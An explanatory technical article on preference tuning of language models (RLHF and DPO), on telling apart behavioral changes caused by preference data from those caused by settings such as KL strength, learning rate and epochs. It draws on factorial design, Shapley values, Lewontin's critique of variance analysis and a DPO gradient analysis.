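# Attributing behavioral change in preference-tuned models to data or to hyperparameters

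## What is preference tuning, and which of its ingredients can change a model's behavior?

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. The two main methods for this last stage are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF became well known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). DPO, a simpler method from 2023, optimizes the same objective without reinforcement learning.

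Preference tuning can improve a model's answers, but it can also change traits the developer did not intend to change. A tuned model may write longer answers, use more bullet points, refuse more requests or agree more readily with the user. These changes can come from the preference data or from the training settings, mainly the strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Telling the two sources apart requires some knowledge of what each does during training.

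### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open-source training tool, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. A dataset's composition is the set of prompts, responses and labels it contains, and their proportions.

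Human annotators supplied the labels for InstructGPT. Language models now supply many of them, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an October 2025 account of how the company trained its small model SmolLM3, describes two common recipes. In the first, a strong model and a weak model answer the same prompts, and the strong model's answer counts as chosen. The SmolLM3 team built more than 250,000 pairs this way, using Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. In the second, the model in training writes several answers itself, and an external grader scores them. Nobody judges the individual answers in the first recipe, so its labels reward any trait that regularly separates the strong model's answers from the weak model's, including length and formatting.

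Before preference tuning, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the comparisons that followed. One copy of the resulting model, usually called the policy, is then trained on preferences. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen and is used to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimization for the case where a model learns so much from the reward that its performance drops outside the training distribution.

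The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model is the KL divergence. It is estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model. A divergence of zero means that the two models give every response the same probability.

### Two routes: RLHF and DPO

RLHF turns the pairs into a reward model first. This is a separate network that assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y given a prompt x. Training fits the scores so that the probability of the chosen response beating the rejected one equals σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c and y_r are the two responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy π to maximize

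expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. β therefore bears directly on at least one behavior, the diversity of the output.

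The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The reward, which comes from the data, and β, which is a hyperparameter, affect the optimal policy only through their ratio.

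DPO starts from that formula and solves it for the reward. Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, the part of the formula that nobody can compute cancels, and the policy can learn from the pairs directly. Define the preference margin as

Δ = [log π(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_c | x)] − [log π(y_r | x) − log π_ref(y_r | x)].

It records how much more the policy favors the chosen over the rejected response, in log-probability, than the reference model does. The DPO loss for one pair is

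−log σ(βΔ),

and training lowers its average over the dataset.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, βΔ is 1 when Δ reaches 10, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. With β = 0.01, the same loss requires Δ = 100. A smaller β therefore requires a much larger departure from the reference model before the loss on a pair becomes small. Hugging Face's documentation describes β in one place as the strength of the preference signal and in another as a limit on deviation from the reference model. Both descriptions are correct, since β multiplies the gradient, so a larger β makes the gradient from each pair larger at first, and it also makes that gradient fade at a smaller Δ.

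The loss depends only on the margin, so the policy can lower it by making the rejected response less likely, even while the chosen response also becomes less likely. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course based on the textbook, Lambert shows a run on a 1-billion-parameter model in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses falls. When both responses lose probability, other responses gain it, so the model may become more likely to give answers that appear nowhere in the dataset.

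Both routes remain in use, though both have changed somewhat. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among recent models whose developers used DPO or a variant, and considers it a way to get a good model rather than the best one. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty has changed. The first RLHF work on language models used a controller that raised and lowered β to hit a target KL divergence, and later practice settled on a small fixed value. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, drop the penalty altogether. "KL strength" can therefore refer to a fixed value, one that varies during training, or zero, and anyone comparing two RLHF runs has to establish which applies to each.

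### What each setting does in the training loop

A DPO run consists of repeated updates. In each one, the program draws a batch of pairs, computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model, averages the loss, and moves the policy's weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and the batch size is the number of pairs used for it. Larger batches give steadier updates but fewer of them per epoch, which is one complete pass through the data. β shapes the loss and partly trades off against the learning rate.

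The number of updates follows from the rest:

updates = epochs × pairs ÷ batch size.

At a batch size of 128, one epoch makes about 469 updates on 60,000 pairs and about 78 on 10,000. A team that cuts its dataset from 60,000 pairs to 10,000 and changes no settings therefore also cuts the number of updates to a sixth. It could run six epochs to get back to 469, but then the policy trains on each pair six times instead of once. Many recipes also raise the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of a run, which in a one-epoch run is about 47 updates with 60,000 pairs and 8 with 10,000. A comparison of datasets of different sizes has to equalize either epochs or updates, since it cannot equalize both at the same batch size.

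How much preference tuning changes the policy depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β. The stopping point should matter little if training reached an optimum, whose location depends on β and the data, but a run of a few hundred updates stops well short of one. For a pair that appears with only one label, the loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, reports that performance rises with tuning up to a point that differs by task, and that further tuning hurts.

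These settings can make a large difference even when the data stay the same. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one preference dataset with many combinations of learning rate and β. The best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, which corresponds to an 84.5% chance that the best model wins a comparison with the worst. The whole gain from preference tuning over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between neighboring combinations could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap larger than the whole gain from preference tuning.

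Some evidence on the other settings comes from neighboring stages of training. Hugging Face compared supervised fine-tuning runs that packed several examples into each sequence with runs that did not. Packing reduces the number of updates per epoch, and at the same batch size of 128 it substantially lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions. Training for five epochs instead of one nearly doubled the score on one coding benchmark. *SmolTulu* (2024), an older study, found that in models of under 2 billion parameters, higher ratios of learning rate to batch size helped mathematical and scientific reasoning, while lower ratios helped instruction following. A setting can thus change which abilities improve as well as how much the model changes overall.

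β also carries a trap for anyone who compares papers. Developers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model with β = 5, which looks enormous beside Hugging Face's default of 0.1. The loss in *Olmo 3*, however, divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response. For two responses of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), β = 5 in that loss weighs the ratios like β = 0.01 in the ordinary one; for responses of 50 tokens the equivalent is 0.1. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a new way to weight tokens, starts from the same SFT model and keeps about 80% of the same preference data, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the one behind the released Olmo model. If the two resulting models wrote answers of different lengths, the change of data, of loss, of β and of learning rate would all be candidates.

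### Which behaviors, and how to measure them

"Behavior" here means something an evaluator can count in a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. Six behaviors recur in discussions of preference tuning.

| Behavior | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Answer length | Mean or median number of words or tokens per response |
| Formatting | Share of responses with headings, lists or bold type, or the number of such marks per response |
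| Refusal | Share of requests that the model declines, with separate counts for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resemble them |
| Sycophancy | How often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects, or shifts toward an opinion stated in the prompt |
| Diversity | How much several responses to one prompt differ, for instance in wording or in meaning |
| Win rate | Share of head-to-head comparisons that the model wins against a fixed opponent |

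A short script can count words and bullet points. Refusal and sycophancy usually need a human reader or a second model to classify each response, so the result depends partly on the threshold for each label. To measure length, the evaluator must fix how randomly the model samples its words and how many tokens it may produce. A low token limit cuts off the long answers that the measure should catch.

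Win rate is the most common of the six and the hardest to interpret. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, human labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Most current evaluations use a language model as the judge. Such judges can favor whichever answer comes first, and they tend to favor longer answers. Mahadik and colleagues therefore ran some comparisons in both orders and included a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that corrects for length. Without a length correction, a higher win rate may only mean that the answers got longer.

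### One release, two changes

Suppose a team replaces the preference dataset and lowers β from 0.1 to 0.05 between the first and second versions of an assistant. On the same test prompts, the average answer grows from 220 words to 310.

The chosen answers in the new dataset may simply be longer than the rejected ones, whereas the old dataset was balanced. Or the old dataset may already have favored longer answers, and the lower β let the policy move further in that direction. The new data may also favor length only mildly, so that β = 0.1 would have limited the effect and the extra 90 words required both changes. And if the new dataset is larger and the team kept to one epoch, the cause could be the additional updates, which no release notes mention. All of these explanations predict 310 words. More test prompts will not distinguish between them, because the team has only two models, one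 trained with the old data and the old β and one with the new data and the new β. Models trained on the old data with the new β and on the new data with the old β could help, but they do not exist.

Mahadik and colleagues advise developers to search again for a good learning rate and β whenever they change the preference dataset. This is sensible advice for getting a good model, but it means that even a careful team will change the data and the settings together.

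The team's next step depends on the cause. If the data are responsible, the team can remove or relabel pairs until the chosen answers are no longer systematically longer, which requires annotation and checking. If β is responsible, the team can raise β again, lower the learning rate or stop earlier, which requires some training runs. These runs can need little compute. Mahadik and colleagues used 72 GPU-hours for nine runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs, or about eight GPU-hours per run. If both the data and β contribute, fixing only one may leave some of the extra length.

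Misdiagnosing the cause leads to fixes that do harm. If the problem is in the data, raising β will probably shorten the answers, but it will also weaken everything else the model learns from the pairs, including the improvements the team collected them for. Filtering the data when the problem is in the settings discards good pairs and leaves the policy as far from the reference model as before, so the excess change can appear in formatting or refusals instead.

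## Can a behavioral change be divided between data and settings?

A team that changed its preference data and its settings at the same time needs four models to separate the effects, one for each combination of old or new data and old or new settings, but it has only two. The table gives the mean answer length of all four in words, using invented numbers. "Gentle" settings have a high β and a low learning rate, and "strong" settings have a lower β and a higher learning rate.

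| Invented example | Gentle settings | Strong settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 200 | 210 |
| New data | 220 | 320 |

In experimental design terms, data and settings are the two factors. Each has two levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. The team's first release is the model with 200-word answers and its second is the one with 320-word answers, an increase of 120 words. Real figures would also vary a little with the random seed, which this example ignores.

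The new data add 20 words under gentle settings and 110 under strong ones. The main effect of a factor is the average of its effects over the tested levels of the other, so the main effect of the data is 65 words. The strong settings add 10 words with the old data and 100 with the new, for a main effect of 55. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the same factor: 110 − 20 = 90 words. Starting from the settings gives the same number, 100 − 10. (Some textbooks halve it and report 45.)

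With only the two released models, the team can compute only the total change of 120 words. The data and settings changed together, so their effects cannot be separated, and statisticians call such causes confounded. A one-factor-at-a-time ablation starting from the old release would add the 220-word and 210-word models. Anyone who saw only those two and the baseline would probably predict 230 words for the combination, which is 90 words too low.

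A full factorial design runs every cell, which becomes expensive as factors are added. Three factors with two levels each make 8 cells, and five make 32. A fractional factorial design runs only a balanced selection of the cells, but it cannot separate some effects from each other. Suppose the team also wants to test the number of epochs but can still train only four models. It trains the old-data, gentle model and the new-data, strong model for three epochs, and the other two for one. Suppose also that epochs have no effect, so the lengths are those in the table. The three-epoch models average 260 words and the one-epoch models 215, so the team would wrongly report that extra epochs add 45 words. The 45 words are half of the interaction between data and settings. The design gives a single estimate for both effects, which is called aliasing. The designer chooses the aliasing and can list it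 in advance, unlike accidental confounding. Aliasing causes little error when the interaction is small, but in this example the interaction is larger than either main effect.

### The order of the changes decides the split

The data's share of the 120-word increase depends on which change is made first. If the team starts from the first release and swaps the data first, length rises from 200 to 220 words, and the new settings then take it to 320, so the data account for 20 words, or 17% of the increase. If the team changes the settings first, length rises to 210, and the new data add the other 110 words, or 92%. Nothing about the models favors either order, because the second release came from a single training run that used both the new data and the new settings from the first update.

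A common response is to average over the orders. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, does this, and here it gives 65 words to the data and 55 to the settings. Each factor keeps the effect it has alone, and every interaction is split equally among the factors involved, so the data get 20 + 45 and the settings 10 + 45. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, factors with equal contributions get equal shares, a factor that changes nothing gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the shares for each. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to the difference between a baseline configuration and a tuned one, evaluating every mixture of old and new values and giving each hyperparameter its average contribution.

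The equal division is a convention, however, and not a finding about training. Suppose another invented set of models had answer lengths of 200 words (old data, gentle), 265 (new data, gentle), 255 (old data, strong) and 320 (new data, strong). This set has no interaction, yet its Shapley shares are again 65 and 55. Going back to the old data would shorten the answers by 65 words in this set but by 110 in the first, so a developer who knew only the shares could not tell which to expect.

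The shares also depend on how many factors one counts. Suppose the extra 90 words appear only when the new data, the lower β and the higher learning rate are all present. Counting β and the learning rate as separate factors splits the 90 words three ways instead of two, so the data's share drops from 65 words to 50 even though the models are the same.

A hyperparameter's share of the credit for a change also doesn't show what else could have produced that change. In one of Wever and colleagues' examples, the learning rate received most of the credit for a tuned language model's improvement over the baseline. When they instead calculated what tuning each hyperparameter could have achieved, the optimizer's momentum was just as important. Its interaction with the learning rate was negative, meaning that either could largely have replaced the other.

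### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. In another invented example, answers average 100 words with the old data and gentle settings, 120 with the new data and gentle settings, 150 with the old data and strong settings, and 180 with the new data and strong settings. The new data add 20 words under gentle settings and 30 under strong ones, an interaction of 10 words. Measured as ratios, the effects don't interact, because the new data make answers 1.2 times as long under both settings. The order of the changes no longer matters either, because the data contribute a factor of 1.2 and the settings a factor of 1.5 whichever changes first, for a total factor of 1.8.

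In general, if both factors have an effect, they cannot combine exactly by addition and exactly by multiplication at once, so there will be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which two variables act additively on the logarithm of the outcome. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm.

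*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the statistical literature, calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. A reversal is not removable. If the new data lengthened answers under gentle settings and shortened them under strong ones, no rescaling that keeps longer answers longer could make the two effects equal. The 90-word interaction in the first table is removable, but the transformation is roughly one over the length to the tenth power, which is not a useful way to measure answers. The review similarly warns that taking cube roots may remove an interaction but makes little sense unless the outcome was a volume.

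Changes in rates can be measured on at least three reasonable scales: differences, ratios and odds. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) relates these to the linear, log-linear and logistic models that epidemiologists use. Suppose new data raise a model's refusals from 1% to 2% under gentle settings and from 10% to 20% under strong ones. The increase is 1 percentage point under gentle settings and 10 under strong ones, which is a large interaction. As a ratio, the effect is a doubling under both, so there is no interaction. The odds rise by a factor of 2.02 under gentle settings and 2.25 under strong ones. A developer worried about how many users get turned away has reason to prefer percentage points, but readers can't interpret a report of "no interaction" on any scale unless the paper says which one it used.

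Even on one scale, the main effects in a regression table depend on how the analyst coded the factors. The first table fits the equation

length = 200 + 20·D + 10·S + 90·D·S,

where D is 1 for the new data and S is 1 for strong settings, and both are otherwise 0. The coefficient on the data is 20, their effect under gentle settings. If the analyst codes strong settings as 0 and gentle ones as −1, the coefficient becomes 110. With −½ and +½ it is 65. All three equations predict the same four lengths. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives an extreme case: x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is the same function as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, and in the second form the main effects have vanished.

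### Lewontin's objection

Geneticists had a similar argument in 1974 about heritability, the share of a trait's variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. They disagreed about whether a high heritability of IQ meant that schooling could do little. Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), replied that the method was unsuited to the question. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is an absurd way to work out how much of the wall each man built.

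The usual way to avoid this absurdity is to divide the variation in the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) does this by measuring how far the average for each level lies from the overall average. The overall average in the first table is 237.5 words. The old-data models average 205 and the new-data models 270, each 32.5 words away, so the data account for a variance of 32.5², or about 1,056. The settings account for 756 and the interaction for 506, out of a total of 2,319. The shares are therefore 45.6% for the data, 32.6% for the settings and 21.8% for the interaction.

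Lewontin's main objection to such shares is that they are local. They describe one population, with its particular mix of genotypes and environments, and can change when the mix changes even if every genotype responds to every environment as before. The shares for data and settings are local in the same way. If the team trained nine models under gentle settings for every one under strong settings, with both datasets still equally common, the data's share would fall to 31.6% and the settings' share would rise to 41.0%. Their ranking would reverse even though the answer length in every cell stayed the same.

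He also attacked the idea that holding a factor constant would remove the variance attributed to it. Fixing a factor can increase the variance, and the original shares can't be used to predict the result. If the team standardizes on strong settings, the remaining models write 210 and 320 words, and the variance rises from 2,319 to 3,025. If it standardizes on gentle settings, the variance falls to 100.

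Lewontin's advice on variance shares in human genetics was to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities." He wanted to replace them with the norm of reaction, a table or curve of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He allowed one exception, when effects simply add, because then the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and the mix of environments does not matter. But he warned against inferring additivity from a small interaction in a narrow range, since curves that are almost parallel there can cross elsewhere. Likewise, in preference tuning, a study that compares β = 0.1 with β = 0.08 and finds no interaction with the data is weak evidence about β = 0.01.

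*Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, distinguishes how much each cause contributed to an outcome from which cause made the greater difference. When two forces push on a body, Newtonian mechanics gives each its own component of the acceleration, so we can say how much each contributed. Genes and environment have no such components, but we can still ask which makes the greater difference across a given set of cases. Preference tuning looks more like the genetic case. In the optimal policy under the RLHF objective, reward and β enter only as the ratio r/β, and no portion of a ratio comes from its numerator alone, just as no portion of a field's area comes from its length alone.

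Later writers have mostly accepted Lewontin's criticism and argued about how far it goes. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thought its correct points were still under-appreciated thirty years later. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defined the strength of a cause as the outcome with the cause at its actual level minus the outcome with the cause at a stated alternative level, under the same background conditions. In his invented example, plants differ in fertilizer and breed, and the two effects are perfectly additive, which is the case Lewontin considered safe. ANOVA gives a sum of squares of 5,400 for fertilizer and 150 for breed. Yet a farmer choosing between a slightly better mix of fertilizers, which adds 3 units of height, and a complete switch to the best breed, which adds 5, should buy the new breed.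 Additivity makes each comparison independent of the background, but the farmer still has to decide which levels to compare.

Northcott, however, argued that responsibility for an individual case can be divided once the alternatives are stated, contrary to the common view that it never can. The answer changes with the alternatives. This seems right, and it suits preference tuning well. The claim "the new data added 110 words" is complete only if it specifies "compared with the old data, under strong settings," and a single extra training run can then test it.

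Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argued that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate the effect of a variety or a location from the measurable factors behind it, and so hide how hard it is to get from the effect to those factors. "New data" is likewise only a label for a dataset, so an effect of 110 words could come from longer chosen answers, different prompts or a change of annotators.

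Preference tuning has one large advantage over human genetics because a team can copy a dataset exactly and train on it under different settings, so only cost limits which combinations of data and settings it can test. Lewontin noted that nobody can raise the same human genotype in several environments, so norms of reaction for complex human traits cannot be measured.

### Why variance shares depend on the ranges tested

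Machine learning uses a version of this variance analysis to measure hyperparameter importance. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) brought the method, functional ANOVA, into general use with *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*. It extends the calculation above from a small table to a whole space of configurations. An analyst fits a predictive model, usually a random forest, to the results of past runs. For each value of one hyperparameter, the analyst averages the model's predictions over all values of the others. The variance of these averages is that hyperparameter's main effect, and the variance that a pair of hyperparameters explains beyond their two main effects is their interaction. Dividing each variance by the total gives the importance.

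In one test, Hutter and colleagues analyzed results for a topic model across a complete grid of 288 configurations of three hyperparameters. Batch size explained 65% of the variation in the model's prediction error, and its interaction with the rate at which the algorithm forgets old information explained another 18%. For running time, the forgetting rate explained 54% of the variation and batch size 21%. A hyperparameter's importance therefore depends on the outcome being measured. Likewise, β may explain a different share of the variation in answer length than in refusals.

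The averages run over ranges the analyst chose. Wever and colleagues give an example with two hyperparameters that each add exactly one point to a model's score when set to their best value. The first has two possible values. If the second has ten, functional ANOVA gives the first a variance of 0.25 and the second 0.09, because only one of the second's ten values raises the score. Including more useless values makes a hyperparameter look less important, even though the benefit of setting it correctly stays the same.

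Bad configurations can also dominate the result. Hutter and colleagues analyzed a solver for optimization problems and found that, on one benchmark, the main effects explained 55% of the variation over the whole space but only 2% among the best quarter of configurations. Most of the original 55% came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports the opposite distortion. A few combinations with very high errors made every individual hyperparameter look unimportant, so the paper restricted the analysis to the best configurations. Both problems are likely in preference tuning, where Mahadik and colleagues found combinations of learning rate and β that left the model worse than before tuning. Including such runs in a sweep could change whether settings appear to matter more than data.

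Some hyperparameters exist only when another has a certain value. For instance, the weight of a KL penalty, β, exists only in recipes that include the penalty. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) proves that, in such cases, a standard measure of importance attributes some of the upstream choice's effect to the dependent hyperparameter. An analyst could then find β important when the difference actually came from whether the recipe included a penalty. The paper's corrected measure counts only the variation among runs in which the dependent hyperparameter is active and has the same range.

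Functional ANOVA has two limitations that matter more for attribution than any of these technicalities. It does not indicate whether to raise or lower a setting, as *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out. It also normally works on results from a single dataset, as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) explains, so the data do not vary and their share is zero by construction. An analyst can add the dataset as another factor, but the shares will then also depend on which datasets the analyst includes and how often each one occurs. For example, comparing two nearly identical datasets across a hundredfold range of β would make the data look unimportant.

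### What can be asked instead

Developers don't need to divide the 120 words between data and settings, because the practical questions behind the division have definite answers. One such question is how large an effect the new data has at given settings. In the first table, the effect is 20 words under gentle settings and 110 under strong ones. Measuring each effect requires two models that differ only in their data, and the result doesn't depend on the order of changes or on a rule for sharing the interaction.

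A developer who does not yet know which settings will be used may prefer an average over them. The average is 65 words if both settings are equally likely, and 29 if the gentle setting is nine times as likely as the strong one. Either number is legitimate if it is reported with the settings and their weights. An average over unnamed settings, or over whichever ones a hyperparameter search happened to include, is hard for anyone else to use.

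After a release, the team usually most needs to know whether undoing one change would remove the unwanted behavior. Restoring the old data but keeping the strong settings shortens answers to 210 words, a reduction of 110. Restoring the gentle settings but keeping the new data shortens them to 220, a reduction of 100. The two reductions add up to 210 words, more than the total growth of 120, because each removes the 90-word interaction. If the team can accept answers of up to 220 words, either reversal is enough, and it can choose the one that costs less or does less damage to other behaviors. Checking that choice takes only one extra training run.

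The two changes can also be redundant. Suppose the old data under gentle settings had produced answers of 200 words, and each of the other three models had produced answers of 320. Either change alone would then have caused the full growth, and the Shapley shares would be 60 words each. Reverting only the data or only the settings would not shorten the answers, so the team would have to revert both.

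## Are KL strength, learning rate and epochs separate causes?

The examples so far treated the settings as one factor with a gentle and a strong level. Developers choose β, the learning rate and the number of epochs individually, but in DPO these are not three cleanly separate factors. β also affects the size of each update, which the learning rate is meant to control, and an extra epoch changes more than the length of the run.

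### How β enters an update

The DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(βΔ), can also be written as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the preference margin Δ is

−β · e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β σ(−βΔ).

The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at ½, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the margin grows. The β in front scales the derivative from the first update. At Δ = 0 the derivative is −β/2, which is −0.05 for β = 0.1 and −0.005 for β = 0.01.

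Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the model's weights. Training on a single pair, one such update raises that pair's margin by approximately

η · β · σ(−βΔ) · g²,

where g measures how sensitive the margin is to small changes in the weights. At the start σ(−βΔ) is ½ for every β, so β and η act only through their product. A run with β = 0.1 and η = 10⁻⁴ takes the same first step as one with β = 0.01 and η = 10⁻³. Later the two runs separate. At a margin of 50, σ(−βΔ) is 0.38 for β = 0.01 but only 0.007 for β = 0.1, so the second run has almost stopped while the first is still moving.

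*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) tested the prediction about the first step with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and five seeds on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 36,299 human-labeled pairs. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

β also has an effect that no learning rate can reproduce. Suppose annotators compare the same two responses ten times, and nine of them prefer the first. The average loss is then lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.9, which is a margin of 2.2/β: 22 for β = 0.1 and 220 for β = 0.01. The learning rate affects how quickly training gets there, but not where the optimum lies. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue that β merely rescales gradients and leaves the stationary points where they are. The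 example contradicts this, and their own condition for a stationary point has β inside the sigmoid.

The labels can shift the optimum in the same way. If only eight of the ten annotators agree, the best margin falls to 1.39/β. At β = 0.1, that is about the same drop as keeping nine in agreement and raising β to 0.16. Most preference datasets, however, contain no such repeated comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data had only one distinct pair of responses. A pair with a single label has no finite optimum of its own, so the outcome depends more on the learning rate and the length of the run. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proofs that DPO can reach degenerate policies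 under such labels whatever the value of β, and describes early stopping and a lower learning rate as ad hoc remedies.

### A smaller β can move the policy less

On the usual reading, a smaller β loosens the tie to the reference model and lets the policy move further. Kruzhilov shows that this can fail at a fixed learning rate. His model assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the derivative, βσ(−βΔ), drops to a tolerance τ. The tolerance lumps together the noise between batches, the decay of the learning rate and the end of the run. Solving βσ(−βΔ) = τ for the margin gives

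Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the derivative is at or below the tolerance when training begins, and the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, Δ* rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines. With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028. The stopping margin is about 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

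Kruzhilov compared this curve with a sweep of 14 values of β on HelpSteer3, using the same Qwen3 model, SGD, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and six epochs. The table shows six of the 14 values, with each run measured at its best validation epoch. The predictions use τ = 0.0006.

| β | Predicted Δ* | Measured mean Δ | Measured KL per token | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 | 4 |
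| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 | 1 |

KL divergence rises and then falls as β increases. In the rows with several seeds, the standard deviation of KL was at most 0.02, so chance does not explain the peak. The predicted heights are much too large, mainly because the formula gives an upper limit for one pair, while the measurements average over 1,920 validation pairs with very unequal margins. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same sweep, so the agreement in shape is a consistency check rather than a successful forecast. Training in the dead zone still changes the model somewhat, since the model with β = 0.001 moved further in KL than the one with β = 0.02, which reached 0.29.

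KL peaks at a β well below the values that most developers use. It falls steadily from β = 0.01 upward, so a sweep of only that range would have confirmed the usual reading. The table also shows that the margin does not determine KL. The models with β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 have nearly the same mean margin, but the first has almost three times the KL divergence of the second.

The position of the peak depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's derivation, τ equals ε/(ηg²), where ε is the size of the random fluctuations in the margin. If ε and g stay the same, doubling the learning rate halves τ, here to 0.0003. Raising β from 0.0015 to 0.0025 then increases Δ* from 270 to 461 at the original learning rate but decreases it from 924 to 797 at the doubled one. Because the effect reverses direction, no change of scale removes this interaction. The real shift may be smaller than calculated, because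 a higher learning rate can also increase the fluctuations. Even so, a sweep of β at one learning rate may give the wrong sign for another, so a grid over both, like the one Mahadik and colleagues ran, is safer.

### Equal losses, different models

Since the DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, two runs can have the same loss even though one policy favors the chosen responses far more strongly than the other. Kruzhilov looked for this in real training by comparing pairs of runs with the same ηβ. The two margins grow at the same speed at first, but growth slows at a smaller margin in the run with the larger β. The other run can match its βΔ, and therefore its loss, only by moving further from the reference model.

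| Model and data | Smaller β, with its η | Larger β, with its η | Seeds | Largest gap in validation loss | Ratio of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 0.01, 10⁻³ | 0.02, 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 0.005 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.05, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1, 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.003 | about 10 |
| Ministral-3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03, 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.008 | 6.2–8.0 |
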